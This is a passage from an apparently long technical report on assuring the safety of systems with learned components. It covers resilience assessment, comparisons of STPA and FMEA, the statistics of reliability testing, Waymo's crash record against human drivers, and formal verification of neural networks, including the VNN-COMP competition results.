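Hollnagel's other method assesses an organisation. Suppose a delivery company runs 500 vans with this braking system. Hollnagel (2010), in *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?*, lists four abilities that a resilient organisation needs, which later versions call potentials. It must respond to what happens, monitor what could soon become a problem, anticipate developments further ahead, and learn from experience. Assessors adapt a set of general questions to the organisation. For the van company they might ask:

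- Respond: if several vans brake for no reason on the same morning, who can take them off the road, and how quickly?
- Monitor: does anyone compare late and needless braking before and after a software update?
- Anticipate: what would change if the company started delivering in a city with far more cyclists?
- Learn: when a driver reports a late braking, does anything change as a result?

According to *Measurement of resilience potential*, which adapts the method to emergency departments, the general version has 64 questions on 39 topics. Assessors score each answer from 1 (deficient) to 5 (excellent) and combine the scores into a profile for each potential. ARPANSA, Australia's radiation safety regulator, has a question sheet with a column for observations next to the ratings, which helps because a score alone doesn't show what to fix.

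Hollnagel wants the scores to reflect how the organisation typically works, not its latest accident. He also says the right balance between the four abilities depends on the organisation. A fire brigade needs to be better at responding than at anticipating, while a sales organisation may need both equally. The company would make changes, repeat the assessment after perhaps six months and compare the two profiles. Hollnagel does not consider the method suitable for ranking organisations.

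Who answers the questions matters. *Resilience Assessment Grid (RAG) for facilitating safety consciousness* describes nuclear plant staff who thought set procedures could handle any anomaly and were reluctant to rely on anything else. The researchers therefore tied the questions to a class of anomalies that could lead to a severe accident. In another version, they asked operators mainly about responding and monitoring, and the safety division mainly about learning and anticipating. The van company could divide the questions between drivers and managers in the same way.

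Such an assessment might reveal that drivers have been reporting late braking for months and that nobody reads the reports. A fault tree would not normally include this, because unread reports allow late braking to continue but don't cause it.

The van company could hold careful monthly reviews, score well on learning, and still draw the wrong conclusions about when its vans fail to brake. Hollnagel writes that learning requires frequent opportunities, events that are somewhat similar, and a way to confirm that people have learned something. With a learned detector, two missed pedestrians may look similar to an investigator but have unrelated causes inside the network, so an update may fix one and not the other. The company usually cannot check, because the manufacturer controls the software.

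### Comparisons of STPA with older methods

The best controlled evidence on STPA is a small experiment with students. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used fault tree analysis, FMEA and STPA once, each on a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision warning system). The students had two hours of training in each technique and two hours to find software safety requirements with it.

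| | STPA | FMEA | Fault tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements found | 0.443 | 0.326 | 0.231 |
| Share of all types of requirement found | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Average time in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |

The differences in the number of requirements and in time were statistically significant. The students did not find STPA significantly harder to understand or use.

The three shares in the first row add up to 1, so they seem to show how much each technique contributed to the combined set of requirements, not how much of a known list it uncovered. Nobody checked the requirements against accidents or an expert's list, so a group could do well by writing down many trivial ones. The second row avoids some of this problem, and it shows only a small lead for STPA over FMEA. The classification behind that row also came partly from Leveson's own book, which may have favoured STPA.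 Each technique produced only three group reports. STPA yielded 36% more requirements than FMEA but took 23% longer. The experiment is decent evidence that beginners find more requirements with STPA than with fault trees, but weaker evidence that they find more with STPA than with FMEA.

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) applied both methods to a system much like the one in the example, a collision avoidance system that warns the driver and then brakes. They found 21 hazards with FMEA and 22 with STPA, and concluded that the methods give similar results. But only 13 of the 30 distinct hazards appeared in both analyses. Either method alone would have missed more than a quarter of the 30, which seems a good reason to use both. This was a single case, Sulaman did the STPA analysis alone, and a different analyst might have found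 a different set with either method.

The two analyses also gave different results for the detector. In the FMEA, the team multiplied scores for severity, probability and detectability to get a risk number of up to 125. Object detection received 18, and only one of the 21 entries scored lower. The listed effect was that the operator would not receive an alert. In the STPA, a missing, wrong or late detection signal was catastrophic, because the car might then not brake. Sulaman and colleagues had deliberately assumed a simple detection system, so the low score may have been reasonable for the design they studied. For a learned detector it would be badly misleading, because the FMEA score depends on how often the detector fails and how easily someone would notice, which are the things developers find hardest to estimate.

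Supporters of STPA also point to aviation, where Leveson writes that engineers have used a holistic approach to reduce accidents spectacularly. However, the approach extends much older practice, and she says that it has only recently become the usual one for the most complex systems. The fall in accidents is therefore evidence for safety engineering in general, but little evidence of what STPA adds. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner mention a more direct comparison, in which Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes and found hazards that the standard aviation process had missed, especially ones involving software and people. Leveson invented STPA, however, so she may be unusually good at using it.

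All of these comparisons count hazards or requirements on paper. None of them measured whether the resulting designs hurt fewer people.

### Evidence on Hollnagel's methods

FRAM is harder to test by counting, because its purpose is to describe how work happens, not to list hazards. Two competent analysts may also build different models. After expanding the model in his teaching example, making cup noodles, Hollnagel tells readers not to worry if theirs looks different. That advice is sensible in a course, but accepting different models makes it hard to tell when a FRAM analysis is wrong. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, has given the method official recognition by including guidance on it in *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024), but this shows interest in FRAM and is not evidence that it works.

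*The application of resilience assessment grid in healthcare* (Safi, Thude and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the health care literature on the four potentials. It screened 1,365 publications and found 12 empirical studies. Eight were qualitative, three used mixed methods, one was a survey, and none was a controlled trial. The studies had between 4 and 172 participants, and their questionnaires and rating scales varied so much that comparing scores between studies would make little sense.

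Every study reported that the method helped people understand how front-line staff cope with complex work. The scores are mainly meant to track changes over time, but only one study, in a Canadian emergency department, repeated the assessment. It was also unclear how hospitals acted on the suggestions or whether care improved. Safi and colleagues still call the method promising, which seems fair if "promising" means worth testing.

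A separate study in a Danish hospital, *The resilient potential behaviours in an Internal Medicine Department*, identified responding and learning as the areas to improve, and repeated the questionnaire to evaluate the changes. This is better than assessing once, but staff who have just taken part in an improvement project may give higher scores whether or not patients are safer. *Quantifying resilience potentials in construction*, a pilot study on building sites, points out that the questionnaire measures the potential for resilience, not resilience itself. A van company with a high score for responding may still respond badly when its vans start braking for no reason.

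### Cooper's critique and possible replies

Cooper (2020) makes the sharpest attack on this record in *The Emperor has no clothes*. Cooper groups Safety-II with two related movements as the "New View" and says that no peer-reviewed empirical evidence shows whether any of their main ideas are valid, yet regulators in Australia, Britain, the Netherlands and New Zealand have adopted them. Cooper cites a 2015 review of resilience engineering by Righi and colleagues, which considered the lack of well-defined concepts a drawback for field research. Cooper also says that the New View has no practical methods of its own and relies on traditional ones to solve real safety problems.

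Cooper's criticism about methods is wrong, at least for Safety-II, because the same paper describes the steps of FRAM shortly before making that criticism. Cooper is mostly right, though, about the lack of evidence that FRAM improves safety. The health care studies are empirical and many were peer reviewed, so "no evidence" is too strong if it means that nobody has collected any data. But they do not show that patients came to less harm, which is the outcome Cooper is asking about.

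Several earlier works contain possible replies. *RAG* rejects counting accidents as a measure of resilience. Lofquist (2017), in *Jousting with Dragons*, adds a practical reason, which is that the safer a transport system becomes, the fewer accidents there are to learn from, and the less their number helps predict the next one. Suppose the 500 vans injure two pedestrians a year on average. Even if nothing changed, about 40% of years would have one injury or none by chance. A manager who introduced FRAM in January could easily mistake such a year for evidence that the method worked.

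This reply is good where accidents are rare, as in airlines or a single van fleet, but weak for hospitals and building sites, where people already use these methods and injuries are common enough to count. If changes in the number of accidents can neither confirm nor refute the theory behind resilience engineering, its supporters still need to say what other evidence could.

In *HRO and RE*, Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues (2019) suggest instead looking at what people do with resilience engineering and what results, and worrying less about whose definition is right. Their examples of results include research, models and guidelines, which Cooper would probably not accept as proof of safety. But the same approach could extend to operational results. For example, the van company could stage a simulated bad update at twenty depots, ten of which had used one of these methods, and time how long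 each took to notice it and stop its vans.

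## Why can testing alone not show that a learned system is safe?

Counting a driverless car's crashes on the road can show how safe it is for common events, but the rarer an event is, the more driving it takes to show that it is rare. Waymo, an Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several US cities, now has enough miles to compare its injury crashes with those of human drivers. Showing that deaths are rare takes so many miles that the software will probably change before the cars have driven them.

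### How long a test has to last

Take a system that fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, with each failure independent of the others. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is

P(no failure in t hours) = e^(−λt)

A high failure rate would make a long clean run an unlikely piece of luck. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λt) = 0.05 gives λt ≈ 3, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is

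λ ≤ 3/t

For airliners, the target for catastrophic failures is about one per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion flight hours without one, or about 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would still need about 342 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written for NASA in 1993, Butler and Finelli argued that testing alone cannot show that life-critical software is reliable enough. They considered a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights, and calculated that engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. Littlewood and Strigini published much the same argument that year. They showed, and Bloomfield and Rushby repeat, that a system that has run for n hours without failure has only about a 50% chance of running for another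 n hours without failure, given no other information. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to driverless cars. About 1.2 people die on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a US rate of between 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, which would put the required distance between 214 and 273 million miles. One death during the test raises the requirement from 250 million to about 395 million miles, and a second raises it to 525 million.

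Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test, because it has only a 22% chance of driving 250 million miles without a death.

The public may not accept driverless cars that are only as safe as human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, as saying that it would be a disaster if driverless cars caused even a tenth of Germany's roughly 3,200 annual road deaths. They think driverless cars may plausibly need to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. Demonstrating a hundredfold improvement would take 25 billion miles of driving without a death.

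Systems can become more reliable as developers repair the faults they find, but extrapolating from that trend does not remove the need for impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried this extrapolation with data from six experimental programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs at first and on fewer than 0.1% after five repairs. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to be reliable enough for flight, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of testing. The last faults rarely cause failures, so finding them takes almost all of the testing time.

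### Why old miles count for less after an update

The 3/t limit assumes that the system stays the same throughout the test. Waymo's fleet had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and 271.3 million by June 2026, according to Waymo's regularly updated web page *Safety Impact*. Even at that pace, roughly 4 million miles a week, one version of the software would have to run unchanged for about 15 months to cover 250 million miles.

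If the company instead released a new version every two months, each would cover about 33 million miles. If a version had no deaths, the company could conclude only that its death rate is below about 9 per 100 million miles, a limit more than seven times the US average.

With conventional software, engineers can often work out which functions a change affects and keep their safety evidence for the rest. Retraining a neural network can change any of its parameters, which can alter its response to any picture, including pictures it used to get right. Developers can rerun their old tests on the new version, but those tests cover only the cases they saved.

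Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. It argues that splitting them would leave too few miles in each group, and that researchers who evaluated automatic emergency braking also grouped systems from several manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the effect Waymo's cars have had so far. For predicting future safety, though, the pooled record is mainly evidence about how well the company develops and checks its releases, and only indirectly about the newest one. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which, under plausible assumptions, finding and repairing faults makes a fleet safer in the long run even when some repairs are imperfect. This supports optimism about the average release, but any single release could still be less safe than the one before it.

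### Why a test in one place may not hold in another

The calculation also assumes that future driving will resemble the test. Learning theory, the mathematics of how well trained models perform on new data, has the same limitation. Dietterich (2025) points out in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* that its guarantees apply only to inputs from the same distribution as the training data. If a deployed system mostly encounters situations that the training data covered poorly, its error can be arbitrarily large.

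Suppose developers test a pedestrian detector on 3 million randomly chosen pictures and find no errors. By the 3/t rule, the error rate is below one in a million, with 95% confidence. But suppose also that one picture in 100,000 shows heavy snow, and that the detector misses someone in 1% of those. The test would contain about 30 snowy pictures, and the detector would most likely get all of them right. In a city where a tenth of the pictures show heavy snow, the same detector would miss someone in one picture out of 1,000.

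This is a practical concern. Waymo notes that the cities in its comparison have no appreciable snowfall, and in July 2026 it announced that it was preparing to launch in Denver.

According to the National Academies, such a distribution shift can also arise when the training data have gaps or come from a simulation that differs from the real world. The Academies also note that training tends to reduce accuracy on rare cases in order to improve it on common ones, so a system is often weakest where its developers have the fewest tests.

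It is also hard to tell when a learned component has been tested enough. For conventional flight software, engineers can measure whether their tests have exercised every branch of the code. Goodloe explains in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that this does not carry over well to neural networks, because activating every artificial neuron at least once is easy and means little. The lack of a full written specification limits formal verification, in which a computer proves that a program has some property.

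### What prior evidence can add

Aircraft software enters service without 342,000 years of tests because engineers also examine how it works. Conservative Bayesian inference combines the confidence they gain from that examination with evidence from a feasible amount of testing.

Say engineers are 95% confident, before testing, that a system contains no fault that could cause a critical failure. In the remaining 5% of cases it has a fault with an unknown failure rate λ. If the system then runs for n hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another 10n hours without failing is

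(0.95 + 0.05x¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05x), where x = e^(−λn)

The method is conservative because it uses whichever λ makes this probability lowest. If the engineers start out 95% confident, the lowest value is about 96%. If they start out 50% confident, it drops to about 60%. With no prior evidence, if all failure rates seem equally likely, the probability is only about 9%. Most of the assurance therefore comes from the prior confidence, and the test adds a little.

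Bloomfield and Rushby combine this with "bootstrapping", in which each year of safe operation supports the next. An aircraft type may need assurance for a billion hours over its lifetime, but perhaps only 100,000 in its first year, when few aircraft are flying. Given strong prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to start. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, objects to bootstrapping from tests and accumulated experience alone, but accepts it when justified prior confidence supports it. He points out that early users face a higher risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider this ethical because the estimated risk is tolerable from the beginning.

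The 95% has to come from outside the formula. In conventional software it comes from understanding the design, but developers lack that understanding of an opaque network. It is also implausible that a learned detector has no faults, since the National Academies say that such perception systems "will never be perfect". Developers could instead claim that the detector's failure rate is very low, but they would need a reason other than the test miles, or they would be counting the same evidence twice. Bootstrapping also relies on the future being like the past, so its users have to justify it again after every software update.

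### What Waymo's crash record shows

Crash counts are much more informative about frequent events than about rare ones. In the latest peer-reviewed comparison with human driving, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) analyzed 56.7 million driverless miles. The largest reduction they found was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

As an independent check, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. Driverless car companies had to report even trivial contacts to the US road safety regulator, while many human drivers do not report their crashes to anyone. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a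 reasonable person would have called the police. Of the crashes they judged "yes" or "maybe", 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate ÷ human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| With nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| From the side or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
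| Waymo car runs into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Another vehicle runs into the Waymo car from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

The overall difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the last two rows provide almost no information. Based on these data, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists could be anywhere from less than half to more than three times the human rate.

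Waymo's own figures cover over five times as many miles. Its *Safety Impact* page reports about 183 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the 1,024 that a benchmark predicts for human drivers over the same distance. The reduction is between about 79% and 85% after allowing for chance in Waymo's count, but not for errors in the benchmark. There were 9 injury crashes with cyclists where the benchmark predicts 65, and 7 with pedestrians where it predicts 93. The improvement was smallest in front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against a predicted 169.

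However, the comparison with human drivers depends heavily on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues put the figure at 1.27. Waymo includes an estimate of injury crashes not reported to the police, about 32% of the total. This explains nearly all of the difference between the two benchmarks in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's benchmark would still be more than three times as high without it. Most of the remaining difference is probably due to Waymo adjusting its benchmark to the busy districts where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area.

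Waymo's current injury rate of 0.67 is about 55% lower than the overall human rate of 1.49 reported by Teoh and colleagues. This comparison probably understates the reduction, since it ignores unreported injuries among human drivers. It is therefore secure that Waymo's rate is lower, but the size of the reduction is much less certain. In September 2026 Waymo wrote that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. The same calculation using Teoh and colleagues' rate gives about 220 crashes, so "at least" is not justified.

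A weakness of the IIHS result is that the researchers relied on crash descriptions from the companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify such descriptions by a similar standard. Among crashes where the report named a police agency, the model classified 46% as not worth reporting, from descriptions that did not mention the police. Teoh and colleagues found that 16% of the crashes they excluded showed some police involvement. Adding back 16% of the excluded driverless Waymo crashes would raise Waymo's rate to about 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate.

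Another criticism is that empty cars have no occupants to injure. About half of the driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty. Jang calculated that, for driverless cars generally, the lack of occupants explains about 42% of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that its crashes in which an airbag inflated are also down by 82%. The exact injury figure remains in doubt, but the airbag data make it very unlikely that empty cars explain most of the improvement.

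Insurance claims avoid the problem with police reports. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles, found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

The average driver may also be the wrong comparison. Streetsblog (2026), a transport news site, calls that bar "way too low" in its headline. Teoh and colleagues note that the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that beating it does not make a driverless car "safe". The comparison can still show whether replacing typical drivers reduces injuries. Replacing them with Waymo's cars almost certainly does, on the city streets where Waymo has driven so far. Nobody can do the same calculation for Waymo's competitors, because they do not publish their driverless mileage (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often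 than people*, 2026).

### Deaths, new cities and rare events

Waymo has passed 250 million miles, but that does not establish how its death rate compares with that of human drivers, because the threshold applies only to a fleet that has had no deaths and has run the same software throughout. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers covering Waymo's 271 million miles would have been in about six fatal crashes.

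Waymo does not publish fatal crashes separately. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the benchmark predicts, or about 3 instead of 58. Allowing for the small number of crashes, the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. If at most one of the three was fatal, the difference from the expected six fatal crashes would be statistically significant, but with two or three it could be chance. Waymo says it has not driven enough to judge deaths on their own.

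In a new city, evidence about serious crashes builds up more slowly than evidence about injury crashes overall. After 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo (2026) reported 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, a statistically significant difference. It had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries, but a typical driver would have had only about 1.2 over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as that driver would have a 30% chance of having none. By June 2026 the distance had grown to 8.6 million miles, still without such a crash, and the chance had fallen only to about 15%. Waymo can collect this evidence only after its cars have started driving in the city, and the comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has few miles.

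Some dangerous behaviour hardly appears in crash statistics. A car can pass many stopped school buses before it hits a child, and Waymo recalled its software because of this behaviour, not because of a rise in injuries. The statistics also treat crashes as independent events, but cars with the same software may all make the same mistake on the same day.

### Simulation and scenario tests

Developers cannot wait for a child to run out in front of every new software release, so they stage such events on test tracks or in simulation. In scenario testing, they divide the operational design domain into types of situation and test each separately. The overall crash rate is then a sum over the scenarios:

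crashes per mile = Σ (occurrences of the scenario per mile) × (probability of a crash when it occurs)

Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars once in 100,000 miles. If developers simulate this 30,000 times, with different speeds, distances and lighting, and the car never hits the child, the 3/t rule puts the probability of a collision each time a child runs out below 1 in 10,000. Multiplying that by the rate at which children run out gives less than one such collision in a billion miles. Showing this on the road would take 3 billion miles.

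However, the result is reliable only if the simulated children vary as much as real ones and the simulated pictures cause the same errors as real camera pictures. The National Academies call a mismatch between simulation and reality "sim-to-real shift" when it affects training, and it can also make test results misleading. If the simulation gives the driving software the child's position directly instead of pictures, it does not test the learned detector. Developers also need real driving data to estimate how often children run out into the road.

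Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first result is not very surprising, since a driverless car is never drunk and is designed to keep to the speed limit. The second is more informative because the software had to respond to someone else's mistake. But replaying human crashes cannot reveal kinds of crash that only a driverless car would cause.

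A risk estimate summed over known scenarios leaves out any scenario that nobody has thought of, however dangerous it is. Dietterich recommends deliberately choosing training data that covers every known scenario, and counting anomalies and near misses in service to discover new ones. Some near misses are easy to overlook. If a pedestrian jumps out of the way, the car may record that it kept the required two metres away and report no problem. To catch such cases, developers have to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had stayed put.

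## What can be proved or explained about a learned component's behaviour?

Solvers can now prove that a small neural network obeys a precise rule, often within seconds. For a network that recognises pedestrians, writing down the rule is the harder problem. Explanations of single decisions do not need such a rule and can help developers find mistakes, but they give much weaker assurance than a proof.

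### Requirements and weights

Engineers who write aircraft software start from requirements and a safety analysis. They turn these into a specification, then a design, then code, and at each step they have to show which requirement each piece serves. Suppose a train must not move while a door is open. A reviewer can find the line of code that holds the brakes on when a door sensor reports "open", and a tester can open a door and try to drive off. Engineers also trace code back to requirements, and someone has to justify or delete any line that serves none.

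The code that runs a neural network is short and easy to trace, since it mostly multiplies and adds. But the network's behaviour comes from its parameters, or weights. If one weight is 0.0173, no requirement explains why it isn't 0.0174. Training adjusted all the weights together to reduce the loss, so a reviewer can't check a requirement such as "detect people in wheelchairs" at any particular place in the network. The reviewer also can't pick out weights that serve no requirement.

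Tracing also needs a precise requirement to start from. Goodloe calls a specification "actionable" if engineers can deduce from it what would count as wrong behaviour. For a component that computes f(x) from an input x, it has the form

for every x in D, the pair (x, f(x)) satisfies φ

where D is the set of inputs to cover and φ is the rule. For the train doors, x is a few sensor readings and φ fits in one sentence. For a pedestrian detector, x is a picture, and φ would have to separate all possible pictures that contain a pedestrian from all those that do not. A rule about legs fails for a person in a long coat, and a rule about upright shapes also accepts lamp posts. If engineers could write φ, they could probably program the detector directly. They train it because they can't, and a million labelled pictures are only examples of the missing rule.

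*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls part of this difficulty the "embedding gap". People state requirements about things in the world, such as a child ten metres ahead, but a network receives a long list of numbers. A complete specification would therefore also have to define how those things translate into numbers. For a camera, that includes the effects of the lens, the light and the weather.

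Goodloe hopes that researchers can use topology, the mathematics of shapes, to extract usable specifications from large data sets by finding features of the data that any correct network should respect. This is still basic research. For now, Goodloe recommends using machine learning where engineers already have an actionable specification.

### How a solver proves something about a network

Aircraft collision avoidance is such a case. Engineers know how to build these systems by conventional means, so they can state what a correct answer looks like. For ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft, developers trained 45 small networks as an early prototype. Each takes five numbers describing the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and chooses one of five pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved several properties of these networks,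 including that a network always advises "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never does if the intruder is close and on a collision course. The inputs are physical quantities, so the embedding gap hardly arises.

Such a proof covers every combination of inputs in a region, which no number of tests could do. An invented network shows how this works. It has two inputs, *a* and *b*, which are the brightness of two patches of a picture on a scale from 0 to 1. It has two artificial neurons of a common type called a ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero:

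h₁ = max(0, a − b)

h₂ = max(0, b − a)

score = 0.35 − h₁ − h₂

The network outputs "pedestrian" if the score is positive. A picture with brightnesses a = 0.6 and b = 0.5 has a score of 0.25, so the output is "pedestrian". The property to prove is local robustness, which means that small changes to this picture do not change the output. Here each brightness may change by up to 0.1.

The solver first works out bounds. Since *a* lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and *b* between 0.4 and 0.6, the difference a − b lies between −0.1 and 0.3. So h₁ is at most 0.3 and h₂ at most 0.1, and the score is at least 0.35 − 0.3 − 0.1 = −0.05. That is below zero, so it proves nothing. But the bound is too pessimistic, because h₁ and h₂ cannot both be positive. The solver therefore splits the problem:

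- If a ≥ b, then h₂ = 0, and the score is at least 0.35 − 0.3 = 0.05.
- If a < b, then h₁ = 0, and the score is at least 0.35 − 0.1 = 0.25.

The score is positive in both cases, which completes the proof. If each brightness may change by 0.15 instead, the property is false, because the score is −0.05 when a = 0.75 and b = 0.35. The solver reports this pair as a counterexample.

Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so verifying a network with *n* of them may require checking up to 2ⁿ cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues showed that the verification problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in the worst case. In practice, solvers can avoid most of the case splits. A neuron needs no split if its input is always positive or always negative throughout the region being checked. Reluplex postponed splits for as long as possible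 and never had to split many of the ReLUs. Larger networks and larger regions usually leave more neurons undecided, and each further split can double the work.

### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu networks, some properties took seconds, others took days, and some runs never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within a limit of 116 seconds each. The tools proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in 47. Each counterexample gives developers a specific situation to examine before any aircraft flies.

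The competition grew between 2025 and 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 30 sets. The tool α,β-CROWN won both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, though 1,080 of these were about text classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. Its results on some of the other sets were as follows.

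| What the tool had to prove | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu gives suitable advice | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small pixel changes do not alter the label (VGG16, an image classifier) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, for small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| The same, for traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
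| A tiny camera movement does not alter the label | 0.5–7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |

Factors other than the number of parameters clearly affect how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but in some of its problems only a single pixel can change, which probably leaves most neurons fixed. The vision transformers are a newer type of network with more complicated arithmetic. Their developers had already made them shallow and narrow so that the tools might be able to verify them, and they label only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

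The traffic sign result is the most worrying for driving. Two of the three networks labelled over 95% of German test signs correctly. Yet α,β-CROWN found a permitted change to the pixels that altered the label in 36 of the 45 problems, and no tool proved robustness for any of the 45.

The National Academies judged in 2025 that verification was "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception models. That still seems right. VGG16 dates from 2014, and the only object detector in the 2026 main track was a cut-down version that takes 52-by-52-pixel images as input. α,β-CROWN proved the required property for 66 of the detector's 72 problems, but that property was only that at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the same object.

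Verification tools can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although an AI coding agent wrote it in two months. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This result deserves some suspicion because ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere, and a false proof would be hard to expose on this set, since its designers had removed the pictures for which they could find counterexamples. The organisers want tools to eventually output proofs that others can check.

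Even a correct proof usually applies to a network that calculates with exact numbers. Real computers round, and the result can depend on the order of the additions, so Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that such proofs do not automatically hold for the deployed network. In the 2026 results, on a set of 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while two other tools each found 17 counterexamples. At least one property must therefore have been both "proved" and "refuted", probably because of rounding. The judges penalised nobody. Their rules accept a counterexample that misses the required values by up to 0.0001, but do not treat it as a refutation of another tool's proof.

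### What a robustness proof leaves open

Suppose a solver has proved that a real detector keeps reporting a pedestrian in one photograph when every pixel changes slightly. The proof assumes that the original answer was right. If the detector had missed the pedestrian, the same method could have proved that it also misses her in all the slightly altered versions of the photograph.

The region is also tiny compared with ordinary changes on a street. If the pedestrian takes one step to the side, thousands of pixels change by far more than the proof allows. In the camera movement problems in the table, typical movements were a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, which is less than a car's camera moves when someone shuts a door. The National Academies point out that changes in the weather often cannot be described as simple changes to pixels.

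One way around this is to attach a second network that generates pictures. In another set of problems, this generator takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle that far ahead. The network being checked then estimates the distance from the picture. The tools treat the two networks as one, so the property can again be stated in metres, as a requirement that the estimate stay close to the true distance. α,β-CROWN proved this property in 8 of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12. A property in metres is much closer to what an engineer wants to know, but the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so it would not cover a lorry in fog if the generator never produces one.

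Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this tends to make them less accurate. Goodloe cites strong evidence that image classifiers can be robust or accurate, but not both. The 2026 competition included networks trained for provable robustness on small pictures in ten categories. One network, trained to withstand changes of 2 brightness levels out of 255, labelled 83.5% of test pictures correctly, and a solver could prove robustness for 66.0%. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8 levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. A car maker would be very unlikely to accept so many extra mistakes on ordinary pictures in exchange for proofs of robustness to slight changes.

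A proof about a single output also doesn't show that a whole journey is safe. A collision avoidance network might give reasonable advice at every moment and still alternate between left and right until the aircraft collide. VNN-COMP is mostly about checking networks on their own. Sasaki et al. (2026) report on a sister competition for checking them as part of a moving system, where each output affects the next input.

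### Checking the space between training examples

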